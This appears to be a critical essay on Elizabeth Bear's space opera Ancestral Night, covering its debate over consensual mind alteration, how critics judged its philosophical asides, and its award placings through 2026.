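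Whatever Bear intended, the scene is good evidence for Farweather's side. The man isn't forcing Haimey to do anything, but because she could easily change, he expects her to explain why she hasn't, and he already has a medical term for her.

Offenders face official pressure to accept rightminding. When Farweather refuses, the Synarche respects her decision and locks her up. Any society would probably have to lock up a violent pirate, and the offer of treatment gives her an alternative, so this is less coercive than it sounds. It would be much more coercive if her refusal kept her in prison longer than her crimes deserved. The killer in "Covenant" has a similar choice, and since he faces life in prison, he has a strong reason to agree to treatment.

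### Who holds the controls

Bear's worry about domestic abuse suggests a simple rule, that only a brain's owner should adjust it. Connla is an awkward case for this rule because he fully controls his own fox and uses it to get rid of his conscience, the part of his mind that other people most need him to keep.

Haimey's habits suggest a better rule. She knows what her temporary changes are, and they wear off, so she can regularly reconsider them with her usual judgement. Her clade meant its conditioning to be permanent, and the Synarche left her unable to tell what it had altered.

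But nobody would want a serial killer's treatment to wear off every half a day. For people like him, someone else has to control the treatment, and that person has to be trustworthy. "Covenant" gives reason to worry about this. While the killer waits for treatment, the state keeps him at home by making him terrified of going outside, and everyone has heard of prisoners who burned to death because they couldn't make themselves leave the building. The Synarche's officials have presumably been rightminded themselves, yet Haimey runs into corrupt ones at the first station she flees to.

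enne, another BookWyrm reader, takes a moderate view of all this. The Synarche seems to involve a lot more consent than similar systems do, and rightminding is a useful tool that people can misuse, like any other. That is reasonable, but Haimey was on the receiving end of the misuse twice, and the second time it came from the society she defends.

### Haimey's return to the Synarche

She goes back to it anyway. PopMatters attributes this to her confidence, while RogerBW thinks she comes to understand some major things about herself but ends with much the same personality she started with.

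Her decision to go home to the Synarche can't settle the argument, because a free woman who liked the Synarche would make the same choice as a woman whom others had programmed to serve. The decision still carries some weight, because she now knows what was in her missing memories and has lived for a while without her fox. She knew much less about this life when she first chose it.

A reader on BookWyrm liked the novel's answers and found them "actionable in a personal way, if not at a societal level." This seems about right. Haimey has worked out how to live with a mind that other people partly made, but the Synarche still has no way to deal with Farweather except imprisonment.

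## How critics and award voters judged the book

Readers disagreed about which side of this quarrel Bear was on. She told Locus in 2020 that three groups intensely disliked the novel. One group reads it as a bleak story about mind control, another reads it as utopian propaganda, and the third can't stand long philosophical passages in a woman's voice. Bear doesn't look for reviews, but people tag her on Twitter, so she has probably heard more from furious readers than from typical ones. Of the roughly 6,850 people who have rated the novel on Goodreads, two thirds gave it four or five stars and a tenth gave it one or two.

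The book has been accused of being both a dystopia and propaganda, which could mean that it is balanced or only that it is muddled. The plot gives some support to both accusations. The Synarche appears to have altered Haimey's memories, as governments do in dystopias, yet she ends up defending it.

Bear's remark about a woman's voice is harder to check. None of the critics who found the book wordy objected in print to Haimey being a woman, and the Kirkus Reviews critic accuses Singer, rather than Haimey, of nattering about politics. But Bear has reason to be alert to this kind of prejudice. She says that for some years publishers wanted "fantasy or nothing", especially from women. She credits the change to Ann Leckie, whose *Ancillary Justice* (2013), narrated by what is left of a warship's AI, won a Hugo. After that, space opera by women was fashionable and *Ancestral Night* got a marketing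 push.

### The favourable reviews

Publishers Weekly ran an unsigned review in November 2018, almost four months before the novel came out. The reviewer called it "outstanding", welcomed Bear back to hard science fiction, and thought she had set a high standard for the revival of space opera then under way. The reviewer also praised how she explores whether people define themselves or have their lives laid out for them.

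BookPage gave the book a starred review, mainly for "the profound connection between man and machine" at its heart. The Kirkus critic liked more or less that aspect least, and described Singer as "a chirpy know-it-all". How much a reader enjoys the novel probably depends a good deal on whether they enjoy Singer's company.

PopMatters published the fullest case for the book. Its critic warns that the opening may be hard going, because Bear's characters count time in ans, dias and decians and use many other invented words, but promises that readers who persevere will be hooked. The review praises the novel as a counterweight to grim, cynical science fiction, and also praises small choices such as Bear's use of "they" for any character who hasn't claimed a gender. When Connla flirts with somebody at a station, readers can't tell whether he prefers men or women, so he avoids the usual stereotype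 of the handsome pilot. But the New York Journal of Books reviewer found the role of gender in Bear's galaxy confusing.

The PopMatters critic thought the debates subtle enough that the novel never becomes preachy, and the banter natural enough to help the action along. This opinion is useful, but the critic agrees with Haimey, and people rarely notice preaching when they already share the view. The same review describes her as "deftly" dismissing the pirates' arguments.

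Liptak, in *Elizabeth Bear’s Ancestral Night*, called the novel "a really superb work of space opera" and liked that its humans and aliens mostly get along, with no great war between them. The critic Liz Bourke chose the book for Locus' *Staff Picks* (2019), quoting fellow critic Russell Letson's description of a big book "crammed with a variety of SF motifs", including ancient machines and artificial intelligences. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews found it easy to read but demanding to think about, and finished it "in big gulps".

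### The unfavourable reviews

The Kirkus critic found the novel "impressive at the core" and full of bold ideas, but objected to how Bear gets to them. The critic thought she had clearly aimed all along to bring Haimey face to face with Farweather, and that the plot went through "highly improbable convolutions" to do it. The critic found the main characters annoying more often than appealing, and called Connla "absurdly dull". The critic judged the book weaker than Bear's fantasy novels, where the story grows out of how characters deal with one another and their surroundings.

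The objection to the plot seems fair. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the crew that found this wreck happened to include the one woman whose secret the pirates need. Bear avoids this by making the wreck part of the pirates' scheme, but then the scheme has to be very elaborate.

In *Folded Spaces*, Mandelo complained mostly about repetition. Bear keeps describing how Connla's home culture shaped his body and how other people, but not Haimey, find it attractive. Mandelo found this informative the first time, because it showed how human cultures differ in their use of genetic engineering, but the later mentions added nothing. He made the same complaint about the science, philosophy and politics: "An idea is proposed, so to speak, but not explored." He had lost much of his pleasure in a concept by the time Bear had restated it. He still called the fights near the end breathtaking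 and was fond of the giant mantis, and he judged the book "fair-to-decent".

The New York Journal of Books reviewer found the text "long-winded and excessive" and described it as two parts hard science to one part space opera, in separate stretches that never quite mix. The reviewer called the rest of the crew "barely fleshed out sidekicks despite ample page time". Mandelo's example may help explain why, since Connla can appear often without becoming a fuller character if Bear keeps repeating one fact about him.

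The critics also disagree about who should read the book. The Publishers Weekly reviewer said that anyone who enjoys space opera would love it. The New York Journal of Books reviewer recommended it to fantasy readers who want to try science fiction, and warned that lovers of space opera would be disappointed. Space opera includes both fast adventures and slow novels about imaginary societies, and *Ancestral Night* is mostly the slow kind.

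### Whether the asides are a flaw

Several of these complaints concern how much Haimey and her friends talk. In one aside, quoted in the New York Journal of Books, Haimey is trying to read but notices that she isn't taking anything in because she has started thinking about social history. She finds it "kind of horrifying" that people's bodies at birth once permanently determined their place in society, and she traces her strong feelings on the subject to her clade.

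Bear included such passages on purpose. In Publishers Weekly's *Elizabeth Bear Writes Where the Technology Breaks* (2019), she explained that she had decided to "talk a lot about politics". She also warns readers early on through Haimey, who likes to read long nineteenth-century novels such as *Middlemarch* on the job because their authors wrote for "people with time on their hands". Gary, the Goodreads reader, takes this as a comment on the book itself. The comparison is a good one because George Eliot also interrupts her story to reflect on people in general, and few readers now object.

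None of this shows that the asides are good, but there are better reasons to defend them. Bear told Thornton, in The Fantasy Hive's *Interview with Elizabeth Bear* (2020), that she didn't want to write about galactic wars or the overthrow of an evil empire. Much of the conflict in these books comes instead from people who mean different things by freedom. Without the arguments about freedom, the conflict between Haimey and Farweather would be only a chase around a spaceship.

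The plot also gives Haimey a reason to think aloud. Other people raised her to agree and then altered her memories, so neither she nor the reader can take her opinions at face value. If she only said she was loyal to the Synarche, nobody could tell whether she meant it or had learned to say it. Because she gives her reasons at length, readers can judge them. This might excuse some of the repetition, since people tend to repeat what others have drilled into them.

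It doesn't excuse much of it, though. Connla's looks have nothing to do with Haimey's conditioning. Mandelo's complaint that Bear proposes ideas without exploring them also fits the opening chapter, where Haimey thinks of a serious objection to Singer's debt but keeps it to herself. Her silence is believable, because the subject is awkward and he is her friend, but it keeps Singer, who loves to argue about government, from answering the objection that concerns him most.

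The PopMatters critic quotes with admiration a passage on forgiveness near the end of the book, which is insightful but repetitive. Haimey says that forgiveness is a process, compares it to "a train with many stops", and then concludes that it is a process. But she also makes a real distinction between acting on anger and feeling it. She thinks that forgiving somebody obliges her not to act punitively on her anger, but doesn't require her to promise to stop being angry. That distinction is worth interrupting the story for, though Bear could have cut the train comparison.

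The book's discussions seem to work best when somebody disagrees with Haimey. The New York Journal of Books reviewer, who found the book long-winded, thought Bear's writing "glows" during Haimey's weeks alone with Farweather. The reviewer was responding partly to the attraction between them, but Farweather also argues back, which forces Haimey to give better reasons. However, a reading group member in TTRPBC's *Ancestral Night 2*, who generally likes politics in science fiction, felt the plot "come to a complete stop" in the third quarter, which is probably where these weeks fall.

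Bear makes her arguments through the asides, and the book would have much less substance without them. She could still have cut many of them, particularly those in which Haimey agrees with herself.

### Awards

Award voters rated the book more highly than Mandelo did. *Ancestral Night* was a finalist for the 2020 Locus Award for science fiction novel, which is decided by a poll of readers of Locus, a magazine about science fiction and fantasy publishing. Locus (2020) announced that Charlie Jane Anders's *The City in the Middle of the Night* had won. Bear's novel came second, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2020*. Chuck Wendig's *Wanderers* was third, and Margaret Atwood's *The Testaments*, joint winner of the 2019 Booker Prize, was eighth.

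Anyone can vote in the Locus Awards, though Locus counts its subscribers' votes double. Each voter ranks up to five books in a category. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards* explains that a first place earns eight points, a second place seven, and so on down. A fifth place should therefore earn four points, so two people who rank a book fifth help it as much as one who ranks it first. This favours books that many people like over books that a few people love. Voters cannot mark a book down, so Bear's three hostile groups could have hurt her only by voting for other books.

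None of Bear's novels has placed higher than second in this category. *Grail*, her earlier novel about people with corrected minds, came seventh, and "Covenant" came second among short stories, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database.

Critics often introduce Bear as a Hugo winner, as PopMatters does in its review, but none of her four Hugos was for this book. Two were for the stories "Tideline" and "Shoggoths in Bloom", and the other two, shared with her co-presenters, were for the podcast *SF Squeecast*. The Hugo Awards' *2020 Hugo Awards* does not list *Ancestral Night* among the finalists for Best Novel, which Arkady Martine won with *A Memory Called Empire*. The Science Fiction Awards Database records no award or nomination for the novel other than the Locus result.

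Its sequels have done respectably. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2021* lists *Machine* in seventh place for the Locus Award, which Martha Wells won with *Network Effect*. *The Folded Sky* was a finalist in 2026 and finished fourth. Nnedi Okorafor won that year with *Death of the Author*, according to Reactor's *Here Are the Winners of the 2026 Locus Awards* (2026). Both sequels were also nominated for the Dragon Awards, which members of the Dragon Con convention vote on.

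The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bear, Elizabeth*, updated in November 2025, still describes her as best known for the Jenny Casey novels of 2004 and 2005, about a former soldier with extensive implanted hardware. But in 2026 the White Space books became her first novels to reach a Hugo ballot. LAcon V's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar, and Astounding Award Finalists* (2026) lists them among six finalists for Best Series, a category for stories told over at least three volumes. John Scalzi's *Old Man's War* won on 30 August, according to The Hugo Awards' *2026 Hugo Awards Results* (2026).
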